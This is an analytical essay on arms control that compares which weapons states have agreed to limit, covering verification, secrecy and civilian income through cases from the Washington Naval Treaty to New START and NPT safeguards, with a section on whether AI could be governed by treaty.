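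The risk of exposing secrets and the loss of sales require different remedies. Negotiators can protect secrets by restricting where inspectors go, while a payment could replace the income from lost sales.

The data cannot separate the effect of inspection from the effect of lost civilian income, because distinguishability influences both. A navy can give up battleships without any loss to merchant shipping. A limit on an easily recognised weapon needs little inspection and costs little civilian income, so either effect could explain why all 18 of those episodes ended in agreement. In the dead zone, a limit may require extensive inspection and also cost a lot of civilian income.

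Both concerns appear in the anti-satellite talks. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked that the ban cover the American space shuttle. The Americans regarded it as a civilian craft and refused to limit it, which suggests that they wanted to protect its peaceful uses. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that disclosing information needed for verification could create an unacceptable risk.

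Chemical weapons come closest to a separate test, because the industry was large but the weapons' military role was small. Governments agreed to ban the weapons, and chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. This suggests that a large civilian industry need not prevent an agreement if the rules leave most of its trade unrestricted, although it is only one case.

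Protecting civilian income can also make monitoring harder. The Treaty of Versailles restricted arms production in Germany after the First World War, but many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods. The Germans argued that they needed these factories to earn money for reparations. Inspectors often could not distinguish general machinery from machinery for weapons. According to the historian Richard Shuster, whom Vaynman and Volpe cite, one firm produced artillery while claiming to develop railways. Much of Germany's machine tool industry survived, so the inspectors had to keep returning without warning.

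### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty changes behaviour

Vaynman and Volpe explain which limits states accept, but an agreement may have no effect if its members would have acted the same without it. This selection problem is especially serious for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a government that does not want nuclear weapons gives up little by promising not to build them.

In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 80 have no interest in nuclear weapons, and half of the other 20 will start a weapons programme whether or not they join a treaty. If all 80 uninterested states and 4 of the interested ones join, about 2 per cent of members will start a programme (2 of 84), compared with 50 per cent of non-members (8 of 16). This difference makes the treaty look extremely effective, although it has not affected whether any state starts a programme.

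*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) compares members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members. It uses states' records of joining other treaties to estimate how willing each was to make such commitments, and adjusts for that willingness. Ratification was still associated with a lower likelihood of pursuing nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but a state's general attitude to treaties is an imperfect guide to its nuclear plans. A government that joins many treaties may have quietly decided against the bomb for other reasons.

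Selection can also hide a treaty's effect. If powerful states press the most likely proliferators to join, members will include some of the states that are hardest to restrain, and the treaty will look less effective than it is.

### Whether civilian nuclear programmes lead to weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its members keep their civilian nuclear industries, so its success depends partly on whether those industries make weapons more likely. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation, signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire the bomb, especially if they also faced security threats.

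Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, concludes that the link between nuclear energy programmes and proliferation is overstated. He agrees that an energy programme makes a state more technically able to build weapons, but argues that two political effects offset this. Other governments watch such a programme closely, so they are more likely to discover secret weapons work, and sanctions do more damage to a state that has a nuclear industry to lose.

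The two findings are partly compatible because Fuhrmann studied assistance and Miller studied energy programmes. A country can receive training or a research reactor without building a power station. Selection bias is a problem here too, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for help with civilian nuclear technology.

If Miller is right about sanctions, civilian income can support a limit as well as discourage one. A treaty that permits nuclear power lets states keep income that a ban would have cost them, so they have something to lose if they cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the threat of losing it would lower the value a state could expect after being caught and so weaken the temptation to arm. The effect is strongest when the industry relies on foreign fuel or equipment, which suppliers can cut off.

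### Domestic upheaval as a rival explanation

Technology changes too slowly to explain why two governments sign an agreement in one year after refusing for a decade. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman proposes that domestic political volatility often creates the opportunity for arms control. A new leader, a cabinet change or mass protest makes other states less sure of their beliefs about a country. She argues that this uncertainty, which political scientists usually associate with conflict, can make arms control more likely in two ways.

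States that trust each other may need no formal agreement. If upheaval in one state makes the other less confident, they may hedge by signing an agreement with modest exchanges of information. States that expect each other to cheat also sign nothing, because a deal looks hopeless. If upheaval means the rival may have changed, a deal becomes worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring.

Monitoring can make a deal worth signing even when a state does not trust its rival. Suppose, using numbers that are not Vaynman's, that a deal is worth 10 to a state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 20 without monitoring, or 5 with it. When the chance of compliance is 50 per cent, the state can expect to gain 2.5 with monitoring but to lose 5 without it. At 10 per cent, it can expect to lose 3.5 even with monitoring.

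Vaynman opens her book with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. American officials were arguing over whether the Soviet Union's new leaders meant to cooperate. In late 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had written about Ronald Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's midterm losses. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible, though she acknowledges that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce.

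Her argument and the technological one are rival explanations for any single treaty, but they mostly explain different things. Upheaval at home may decide when governments are ready to seek an agreement, while the technology affects what they can verify once they do. She claims only that volatility makes agreements more likely on average, so an agreement signed in a calm period would not refute her. Money may also matter, because she suggests that public unrest can signal that a government now has to choose between welfare and military spending.

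### Ranking AI against earlier technologies

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because they think military AI systems will look like peaceful ones and states will refuse to reveal algorithms that could expose many other weapons and products. They suggest that governments restrict what states do with AI rather than what they possess, though violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done. Their data set does not test their forecast about AI, because AI is not one of its 24 technologies and its rules exclude semiconductors and high-performance computers, two of AI's main ingredients.

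*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, compares AI with nuclear weapons and with chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions, and ranks AI as the hardest to control on all eight. The dimensions are strategic value, separability of civilian uses, ease of verification, damage to reputation, barriers to entry, available substitutes, warning time, and the overlap of economic and military interests.

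Dasdan's ranking depends heavily on how he describes the older technologies. He rates nuclear technology as separable because inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Vaynman and Volpe rate it as hard to distinguish because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Both descriptions are accurate, but Dasdan's assumes that inspectors are already inside the plant. He also treats chemical and biological weapons as a purely military concern, whereas Vaynman and Volpe give both a high rating for civilian integration. His comparison therefore makes AI's connection to wealth look more unusual than it is.

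The eight dimensions also overlap. Strategic value, separability and the mix of economic and military interests all partly reflect AI's usefulness to both businesses and armies, so the eight unfavourable ratings amount to fewer than eight independent reasons for pessimism. Dasdan's rating of AI as unobservable software is also debatable, because the largest models need computing centres that outsiders may be able to monitor.

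Dasdan also calculates a "Tragedy Index" from five conditions that make cooperation difficult. Each condition scores 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and the index is their geometric mean. AI scores 3,981, about four times the 1,000 for nuclear-age security, although Dasdan describes the difference as orders of magnitude. The ratio also depends on the tenfold steps between scores, which Dasdan admits are somewhat arbitrary. If each step doubled the score instead, AI's index would be only about 1.5 times as high. Bank runs score 1,000, the same as nuclear-age security, although Dasdan notes that deposit insurance largely solved them.

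*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes but does not score five arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START nuclear treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that coordinates export controls. Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, that governments weigh it against secrecy, and that offers of peaceful technology encourage states to join. They consider AI agreements difficult but draw lessons for designing them, whereas Dasdan sees mainly structural barriers.

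The cases support the lesson about verification less than the researchers suggest. Wasil and colleagues contrast the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors with the Biological Weapons Convention, under which a vast Soviet programme went undetected until defectors revealed it. But an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors confirmed the violation afterwards. Governments also agreed to all five arrangements, so the comparison cannot show why governments refuse limits.

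Dasdan's comparison of AI with weapons has the same problem, because it includes only weapons on which states reached substantial agreements. Vaynman and Volpe's data are stronger evidence because they include failures, although the same researchers proposed the theory and designed the coding. Scores like Dasdan's can help identify obstacles to an agreement, but they do not measure how likely one is. Testing whether the scores predict outcomes would require raters who do not know the outcomes to score both limits that states accepted and limits they refused.

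## Negotiations over warships, nuclear tests, missiles and Iraq's weapons

Comparing technologies can show which weapons states agreed to limit, but it seldom shows why. Cabinet papers, memoirs and recordings of meetings sometimes do. Negotiations over battleships, nuclear tests and missiles are especially useful because these had almost no civilian buyers. Cancelling a battleship put shipyard workers out of work, but the government was the only customer, so the treasury kept the money. Officials therefore had little civilian income to protect and could concentrate on security and on the money saved by not arming.

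Coe and Vaynman collected much of this evidence to test their bargaining model, and some of it also fits other explanations.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could not easily afford. Britain had large war debts, the US Congress was losing interest in funding the huge programme it had approved in 1916, and Japan's navy was taking about a third of the government's budget. In February 1922 the three countries, with France and Italy, signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships, the largest warships of the day.

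| Country | Capital ship tonnage allowed | Ratio (United States = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 10 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 10 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 6 |
| France | 175,000 | 3.3 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 3.3 |

With a few exceptions, the five countries also agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years.

The treaty provided for no inspectors, and officials thought they could do without them. Battleships were enormous and took years to build, usually in open shipyards where spies and journalists could see them. In 1932 the British Admiralty called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. French and American officials also thought a capital ship was hard to hide. A navy could exceed the tonnage limit slightly without anyone noticing, but the Admiralty thought a small excess hardly mattered and a large one would soon be detected.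 Rivals would also have time to respond because construction was slow.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the limits restrained spending on large warships for over a decade, while other kinds of arming continued. Some of the competition moved to cruisers, because the 1922 treaty limited the size of each ship but not the number. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed this gap for Britain, the United States and Japan.

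Japan wanted naval equality with Britain and the United States, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. The treaty's limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Better monitoring could not have saved them, because Japan had announced its withdrawal. The ease of counting battleships helps explain why the five powers could reach an agreement, but not why Japan later rejected its share.

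### Why limits on armies and air forces failed

The same governments discussed limits on land and air forces but agreed on none. Countries with conscription could quickly expand their armies from the civilian population, and British officials noted that France could draft skilled mechanics from civilian trades into its air force. Factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because they saw no way to verify where civilian production ended and military production began.

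Inspectors might have helped. Allied inspectors had supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and Coe and Vaynman report that British and French officials thought this had worked. Those officials seem to have judged the inspections too favorably, since many German factories kept machinery that could make either weapons or civilian goods.

Britain was unwilling to accept such inspections itself. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might find out how far British stocks of war material had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain wanted to hide the shortage from France as well as from its enemies. It had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and the French might stop believing the promise if they saw how low the stocks were. American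 officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

Limits on aircraft could also have cost the signatories civilian income, so the risk of exposing secrets may not have been the only obstacle. The British papers that Coe and Vaynman quote describe civil aviation as a problem for verification rather than a trade to protect. This supports their explanation, although they were looking for evidence about verification.

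A different explanation is that governments tried to limit weapons suited to attack. Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the Washington treaty made the Pacific easier to defend by limiting both battleships and fortified bases. Coe and Vaynman looked for this reasoning in conference transcripts and internal British and American discussions, and found little sign that it determined which weapons governments limited. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive. The treaty may still have had the effect Maurer describes, even if that was not why negotiators chose battleships.

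### The test ban and the number of inspections

When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on nuclear tests, they could detect explosions in the air, under water and in space from a distance. Underground tests were harder to identify because their tremors could look like an earthquake's. The Americans and British wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet Union at first said that such visits should be voluntary, because compulsory ones would amount to espionage.

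By early 1963 the two sides had accepted inspections in principle and were arguing about how many to allow. The Soviet Union offered two or three a year on its territory, while the United States had reduced its demand to seven.

An example shows why the number of inspections mattered. Suppose that instruments record 100 unexplained tremors in a year and that five are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random, they have a 14 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site in three visits and a 31 per cent chance in seven. Good intelligence about where to look would raise both figures. Four more visits would have roughly doubled a cheating state's risk of being caught, but would also have given foreign inspectors more chances to look around.

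Soviet officials had military reasons to worry about those visits. According to a top-secret American paper from 1963, which Coe and Vaynman cite, the Soviet Union mainly feared that access to its territory would reveal targets for a nuclear attack, but its leaders also objected to any authority on their soil that they did not control. In 1959 the Soviet Union had accepted inspections in Antarctica, where inspectors would see nothing of its forces at home. This suggests that it did not object to inspection as such.

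American officials sometimes proposed inspections that they would not have considered safe for their own country, because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse them. Public offers from these years are therefore poor evidence of what the United States would have accepted.

In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to verify a ban. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it saved little money, since all three could keep developing warheads with underground tests.

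### SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The failed American proposal of 1964 to freeze missile numbers depended on inspections. American officials had doubts about these because inspectors checking warheads might learn how the weapons worked and how they were meant to get past Soviet defences.

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the two countries agreed in 1972 to limits that required no inspectors. Satellites could now photograph missile silos and submarines but could not reliably count missiles, so negotiators limited the silos and submarines instead. For five years, neither side would build additional silos for long-range missiles, and each would keep its number of missile submarines within a ceiling.

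SALT I did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. The United States and the Soviet Union were both developing missiles with several warheads, so they could keep enlarging their arsenals without building more silos. An agreement that covers only visible capabilities can lead states to shift their spending to hidden ones.

Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites for the success of 1972, but the military balance had also changed. The Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than the United States in 1964, so a freeze would have kept it behind. By 1972 it had caught up in launchers. Because both conditions changed, comparing the two negotiations cannot show how much each condition contributed.

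The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed on the same day, limited defences against missiles. Each country could defend two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first, because it would have less to fear from retaliation. Its rival would build more missiles to overwhelm the defence. The treaty let both countries avoid paying for nationwide defences and removed one reason to buy more missiles.

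### Inspectors and the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not verify this ban well enough, because many of the missiles were on launchers that could move at night.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused because it thought the Americans would use inspections to study other Soviet weapons. American officials later realised that, under the same rules, Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Critics called the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even a Kellogg's cereal plant to Soviet inspectors. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

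One of the main difficulties was a Soviet factory that made the SS-25, a missile the treaty allowed. The SS-25 looked much like the SS-20, which the treaty banned, from outside. The two missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages had different dimensions. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage through a closed canister, so inspectors could check that a missile was not an SS-20 without seeing how the SS-25 worked. The Soviets remained wary, and later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

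Soviet leaders also changed their minds about what inspections would expose. At an August 1986 Politburo meeting about forces in Europe, General Staff chief Sergei Akhromeev objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political members outvoted him. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that much of the old resistance to inspection had been meant to hide such failings. Coe and Vaynman add that inspections could help Mikhail Gorbachev supervise his own military industry.

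Coe and Vaynman conclude that both sides came to see the trade-off between transparency and security as mild. But Gorbachev and his colleagues may have dismissed the generals' warnings because they already wanted an agreement. British ministers had also feared exposing weakness in 1932, and had refused. The scanner is stronger evidence for Coe and Vaynman's explanation, because it reduced what inspectors would learn, regardless of what the leaders wanted.

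The final treaty let inspectors count the existing missiles, watch their destruction, visit certain sites at short notice and monitor the gates of one factory in each country. Less than a month before the signing, negotiators were still arguing about which sites the Soviets could visit.

### How much money the missile treaties saved

There is much less evidence that treaties saved money than there is about inspections. Coe and Vaynman cite an estimate that the United States spent at least $5.5 trillion, in 1996 dollars, on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Saving even 1 per cent of that would have meant $55 billion, but to estimate how much any treaty saved, an economist would need to know what each side would have built without it.

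The INF Treaty eliminated missiles that both governments had already bought, so it could save them only the cost of operating those missiles and deploying more. They also had to pay for destroying the missiles and for inspections. The Soviet Union had the greater need to save money, since its military spending was 15 to 17 per cent of national output by some estimates from the late 1980s. Yet most of the surviving arguments about the treaty that Coe and Vaynman describe concern secrets and cheating, which suggests that the savings made an agreement more attractive but did not determine its terms.

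### Iraq's choice between oil revenue and secrecy

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. It sent inspectors and kept the trade embargo it had imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Unlike a limit on battleships, this arrangement cost Iraq a lot of peacetime income, because the country depended on oil exports.

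Iraq could legally export almost no oil until December 1996, when the United Nations began to allow supervised sales to pay for food and medicine. If Iraq would otherwise have sold 2.5 million barrels a day at $15 a barrel, it lost about $82 billion over six years. The volume and price are round assumptions, so this is a rough estimate. The sanctions caused the loss, rather than disarmament itself.

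Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 and had no weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003, yet it obstructed inspections for years. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed them to protect himself. The United States was covertly helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people on inspection teams. The Special Security Office, which hid Iraq's weapons programmes, also guarded Saddam. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but an inspector who toured them could also learn how to get past his guards.

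Almost all the obstructed visits involved palaces, the security office or similar sites. That pattern alone proves little, since a regime hiding weapons might have obstructed the same visits. The captured recordings are better evidence, because in them Saddam and senior officials discussed whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Earlier investigators had put more weight on his wish to make Iran and enemies at home believe he might still have the weapons.

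American officials largely took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide. They had reason to be suspicious, since Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995, and it planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. More intrusive inspections could have settled whether Iraq was complying, but they would also have made it easier to remove Saddam.

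In Iraq, therefore, security outweighed wealth, although the security was mainly the regime's and ordinary Iraqis bore much of the economic loss. How much revenue Saddam could have regained by cooperating is also uncertain. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq met its obligations on these weapons. If Saddam believed that sanctions would last as long as he stayed in power, he was giving up only a doubtful chance of oil revenue.

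### Arms control as a way to gain an advantage

Both sides can gain from saving money, but governments may also negotiate to gain an advantage over each other. *The Purposes of Arms Control* connects this second motive to a theory of war. If aggressive states cause wars, peace depends on keeping their opponents stronger, and a good agreement restrains the aggressive state. Maurer's examples include the 10-to-6 ratio that Britain and the United States obtained over Japan.

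An unequal treaty can still benefit the weaker side. The United States had far more industry than Japan, so an unrestricted race might have left Japan with less than 60 per cent of the American tonnage, at much greater expense. Japan also obtained a promise that Britain and the United States would not strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. Its chief delegate, Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the bargain over the objections of officers who wanted a ratio of 10 to 7. The treaty's terms are thus compatible with both motives, to save money for all parties and to gain an advantage for some.

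Coe and Vaynman reply that wanting superiority does not explain why governments refuse limits. A government that wants superiority should still prefer a treaty if it could stay just as far ahead at a lower cost. This works if the weaker state accepts its position. When both states want to be ahead, or when they disagree about who would win a race, there may be no ratio of arms that satisfies both.

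Maurer argues that supporters of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty pursued disarmament, stability and advantage through the same agreement, partly because they expected its benefits at different times. One group might value an immediate limit while another expected to gain from it years later. Similarly, two governments could both sign because each expected its position to improve over time.

### Whether limits can work against a state that wants change

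Some sceptics think arms control fails when it is most needed. They argue that states arm because they have political quarrels, so no limit can last while those quarrels are unsettled. In their view, a revisionist power (a state that wants to overturn the existing order) will cheat or leave when the limit gets in its way. Their best evidence comes from the interwar years, when Germany and Japan both cheated on their commitments and the conferences did not prevent the Second World War.

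Coe and Vaynman answer that monitoring can take the place of trust, because a state that immediately discovers cheating can respond to it. But the state must be willing to respond. Germany announced in March 1935 that it was rebuilding its army beyond the Versailles limits, and Britain and France did not stop it. A treaty may even slow the response if governments let their arms industries shrink while it is in force.

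Still, arms control does not always fail. Japan kept to the main limits on battleships for over a decade, and the United States and the Soviet Union, while still enemies, signed several agreements that saved money or reduced particular dangers. Sceptics have a stronger case when they doubt how long limits last, because Japan abandoned them once its leaders wanted a larger navy and were ready to pay for it.

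### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, as VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* recounts, and it provided for on-site inspections. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits, so in the treaty's last years each country relied on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

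Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time. According to *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Washington was not interested because it did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was enlarging its own. In July, *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted a less charitable explanation from Russia's envoy in Geneva, who blamed the American wish to use a "breakaway nuclear capability".

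It is unclear whether the two governments agreed on any informal restraint. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast from two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but Kommersant wrote that no unspoken understandings remained. Some older agreements to prevent accidents and misunderstandings are still in force, but they do not limit weapons.

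The United States wants China in any new agreement. Early in 2026 it gave Russia, China and the other recognised nuclear powers proposals for possible first steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Donald Trump discussed the subject in Beijing in May, but rejected a reporter's suggestion that he was proposing to extend New START and involve China in some way.

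China has reasons to refuse nuclear limits, both to avoid being held to a smaller arsenal and to keep its weapons secret. *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, an analysis on the Polish defence website Portal Obronny, puts China's stockpile at about 600 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the United States and 4,400 for Russia. A freeze would hold China at about a sixth of the American total. China also promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on enough weapons surviving an attack. Revealing their numbers and locations could help an enemy target them, much as Soviet officials feared in 1963. China has also asked the United States to give up missile defence, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted until the Americans withdrew in 2002.

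Russia wants negotiators to take account of British and French weapons as well. President Emmanuel Macron announced in March that France would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size, VietNamNet reports.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", in the words of Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They announced no arms control negotiations or timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. Portal Obronny points out that the five recognised nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without measurable results on arms control.

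More modest steps may be possible. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China notify one another before missile launches. Russia already has such arrangements with both of the others, and China voluntarily gave notice of two missile tests into the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026. A more ambitious proposal is for all three to observe New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers voluntarily. China would probably stay below that number even if it loaded every launcher, so it could easily accept the limit, but its build-up would barely be restrained.

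## Negotiations over nuclear materials and nuclear power

Unlike missiles, uranium has civilian buyers, because the material for a bomb can also fuel a power station. Governments that tried to limit it after 1945 therefore had to consider the nuclear power industry they had or hoped to have. The United States first proposed putting the dangerous parts of that industry under international ownership. When this failed, governments left the plants under national ownership and sent inspectors.

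### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had fewer than a dozen. A group of State Department advisers, led by David Lilienthal and with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, looked for a way to stop other countries from building them. They concluded that inspection alone would fail. If nations ran their own uranium mines and reactors, inspectors would have to prove that none of the material was being diverted to bombs, even though the plants had legitimate reasons to handle it.

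The advisers proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous activity, including uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors that made plutonium in quantity. Nations could keep safer work, such as research with small reactors. If a country then opened its own uranium mine, it would be in violation whatever the mine's purpose. The plan would have made cheating easier to detect by putting the dangerous parts of civilian industry under the authority's control too.

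Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as his negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The authority would take control in stages, beginning with a survey of the world's uranium. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the controls were working.

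Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. All states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect, and would work out controls separately. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to give up secrecy before the United States gave up its bombs, while Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not arming.

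At the end of December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

### Which Soviet objection was decisive

The military objection was that, in the early stages, foreign surveyors would map Soviet uranium deposits and see closed industrial regions while the Americans could still bomb them. Coe and Vaynman describe this danger in their security requirement.

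Gromyko made the economic objection most plainly in March 1947, when he told the Security Council that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the authority's majority and would not hand over the fate of its economy to such a body. An authority that owned the reactors would also have decided where to build them, and so how much nuclear power each country could have.

The military objection was probably decisive. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. It continued throughout the talks and produced a successful test in August 1949. The economic loss, by contrast, was hypothetical because no nuclear power station existed yet.

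Soviet concessions are some evidence for the other view. In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic international inspection of declared plants, and in 1948 it accepted that a ban and controls could start together, though it never accepted foreign ownership. But it risked little by offering these concessions, since Western governments had already said that inspection without ownership was inadequate. Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had dropped their demand for ownership.

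The 1946 talks failed even though there were no nuclear companies or workers to protect. This counts against the idea that a technology is easiest to limit before an industry has grown around it.

### What West Germany, Japan and Italy feared

By the 1960s, West Germany, Japan and Italy were building power reactors and hoped to export nuclear equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty to stop such countries from building bombs. In August 1967 they put forward identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but left Article III, on inspection, blank because they could not agree on who should inspect Western Europe.

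Six Western European countries already had their own inspectors through Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Soviet negotiators regarded this as self-inspection by America's allies and insisted on inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. West Germany and the other Euratom members without nuclear weapons feared that the Agency would displace Euratom. They also objected that France, which had nuclear weapons, would be exempt from the Agency's inspections while selling in the same common market.

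West German officials and companies worried that inspectors from rival countries, especially communist ones, would copy industrial processes. They also expected the nuclear powers to gain civilian know-how from their weapons work. Willy Brandt, then foreign minister, argued in 1967 that the Non-Proliferation Treaty must not widen the technological gap between countries with and without nuclear weapons. The former chancellor Konrad Adenauer likened the treaty to a doubled Morgenthau Plan, the wartime American scheme to strip Germany of its heavy industry. Japan had similar commercial worries and wanted terms no worse than Euratom's.

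### What Articles III and IV gave them

The final text of 1968 addressed most of these complaints. Under Article III, members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material "for the exclusive purpose of verification" that they are not diverting it to weapons. Its third paragraph requires inspectors to "avoid hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties". The fourth lets states negotiate with the Agency "either individually or together with other States", which allowed Euratom to keep its inspectors.

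Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the civilian nuclear industry by affirming an "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", as long as members respect the ban on weapons. They also have a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The treaty does not ban enriching uranium or separating plutonium from used fuel, the two processes that yield bomb material.

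In 1970 and 1971 a committee of the Agency's members negotiated a model inspection agreement that filled in the commercial details.

| Concern | What the industrial states obtained |
|---|---|
| Inspectors might learn trade secrets | A duty of confidentiality, a focus on "strategic points" in the plant, and a right to refuse particular inspectors |
| Competitors in nuclear-armed states would escape inspection | American and British offers in December 1967 to open their civilian plants |
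| The Agency would displace Euratom | Joint arrangements in which the Agency verifies Euratom's findings |
| A ban might close off profitable technology | Article IV |
| The terms might bind them for ever | A conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty |

The idea of strategic points came largely from West German engineers at the Karlsruhe research centre. If instruments measured nuclear material at a few places where it entered, left or changed form, inspectors had less need for access to the rest of the plant.

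The model agreement also capped the inspectors' time. At a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E inspector-days, where E is a weighted measure of how much nuclear material the plant holds or processes. Small plants have a fixed allowance of one and a half inspector-years. A plant with an E of 400 can receive up to 600 inspector-days, and one with four times as much material can receive up to 1,200. Because the maximum rises more slowly than the amount of material, large commercial plants are interrupted less than they would be under a proportional limit, even though they have the most material that could be lost.

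The sincerity of the commercial complaints is harder to judge. Some politicians in Bonn and Tokyo wanted to keep a nuclear weapons option, and fear of industrial espionage was a more respectable reason to hesitate. West Germany signed in November 1969, only weeks after Brandt became chancellor, so the change of government mattered as well as the treaty's text. But the Euratom states did not ratify until May 1975, after settling their inspection agreement with the Agency, and Japan waited until 1976. These delays suggest that the concern over commercial terms was more than a pretext.

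West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands agreed in March 1970 to build centrifuge plants together, in the company that became Urenco. Its most damaging leak came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, an employee of a Dutch subcontractor, rather than from an inspector. Khan took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan in the 1970s, and his network later sold them to Iran.

### How safeguards work

A state first declares what nuclear material it has and where. It also gives the Agency the design of each plant, so that inspectors can work out where material could leave unnoticed.

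The plant's operators then keep accounts much as a bank does. At the end of each period, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 50, ships 60 and ends with 88, then 2 kilograms are missing. The cause may be theft, but it may also be material stuck to the pipes or a slightly inaccurate scale. Inspectors weigh containers and take samples to check the figures.

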